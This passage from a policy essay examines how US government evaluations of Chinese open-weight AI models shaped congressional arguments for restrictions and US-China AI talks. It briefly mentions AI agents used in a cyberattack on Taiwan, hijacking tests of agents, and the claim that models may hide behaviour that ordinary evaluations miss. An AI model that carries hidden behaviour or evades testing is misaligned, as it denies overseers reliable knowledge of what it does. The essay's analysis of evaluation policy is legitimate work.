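According to Axios, the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This attack and the break-ins at South Korean banks are evidence that attackers already use such tools. They don't show how much a better model would have helped, which a controlled test can measure.

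### How the results served the case for restrictions

Within a week of the first DeepSeek report, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used it in a brief to argue that the United States appeared to be winning the AI race "for now" (*New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models*, 2025).

The House committees made more use of a later CAISI result, from its test of GLM-5.3. The two chairmen cited it in their foreword to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which ended the committees' investigation on 20 November and claims to prove that China wants American companies "addicted" to its models. The investigation began in April 2026 with letters to companies that had built on Chinese models, so CAISI's 2026 reports can't have started it.

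The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI will be harder to remove because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They treat CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model as evidence that the danger is growing.

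But the finding supports some of the committees' proposals much better than others. Their recommendations have five aims: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, punishing illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. GLM-5.3's skill at hacking is a strong reason to strengthen defences. It does little to justify stopping an American delivery company from using the model for customer service, because a criminal can download the model whether or not the company does.

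Hijacking results would be the right evidence for limits on business use, because the target there is the company's own agent. In CAISI's most recent published hijacking results, which are for GLM-5.2, no known attack succeeded against the model. The committees conclude that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", which would also make a good hijacking score less reassuring. They have a point, because a test can't prove that a model has no hidden flaw. But the same doubt applies to American models, and if no result could count in a Chinese model's favour, security tests would have little bearing on whether to restrict it.

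Some restrictions came before any test. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, which limits what American firms may sell to a listed company. CAISI's work may have contributed to the instruction to federal agencies that Mao was asked about in October 2026, but worries about how DeepSeek handles data would have been enough to prompt it.

### Effects on talks between the two governments

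The United States and China still agreed to talk about AI after a year of published evaluations. In its angry statement of 9 September, the Commerce Ministry also said that the two heads of state had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, and that China was willing to have "constructive and professional discussions". Mao asked the United States to act on what the two leaders had agreed. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI governance within weeks.

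These statements come from people directly involved in the exchanges. Their complaints concern distillation, sanctions and American "double standards", and they don't mention CAISI's tests. This is some evidence that the evaluations did less damage than the accusations of theft, though officials sometimes raise grievances only in private.

Publishing the evaluations could also, in principle, have helped countries cooperate on AI safety. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese body close to the internet regulator, has published a report proposing cross-border warnings about AI dangers, supported by shared evaluation tools and testing platforms. Concordia AI describes the proposal in *AI Safety in China* and thinks it could shape the regulator's views. Open-weight models are a convenient place to start, because laboratories in different countries can test the same file without sharing secrets.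 If Z.ai did take Kimi K3's score from the British and American assessment, one Chinese company already trusts that assessment enough to publish a score from it.

Most of the obstacles come from elsewhere. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in AI and stay out of Beijing's framework. Countries that accepted such terms would find it hard to share tests with both the United States and China. When an official calls an evaluation a contest with "adversary AI", as Lutnick did, Chinese scientists also find it harder to cite the results at home.

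The dialogue could set up a standing contact for institutes in either country to give the other's developers advance notice of alarming results. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that a Chinese developer will sometimes use extra time to prepare.
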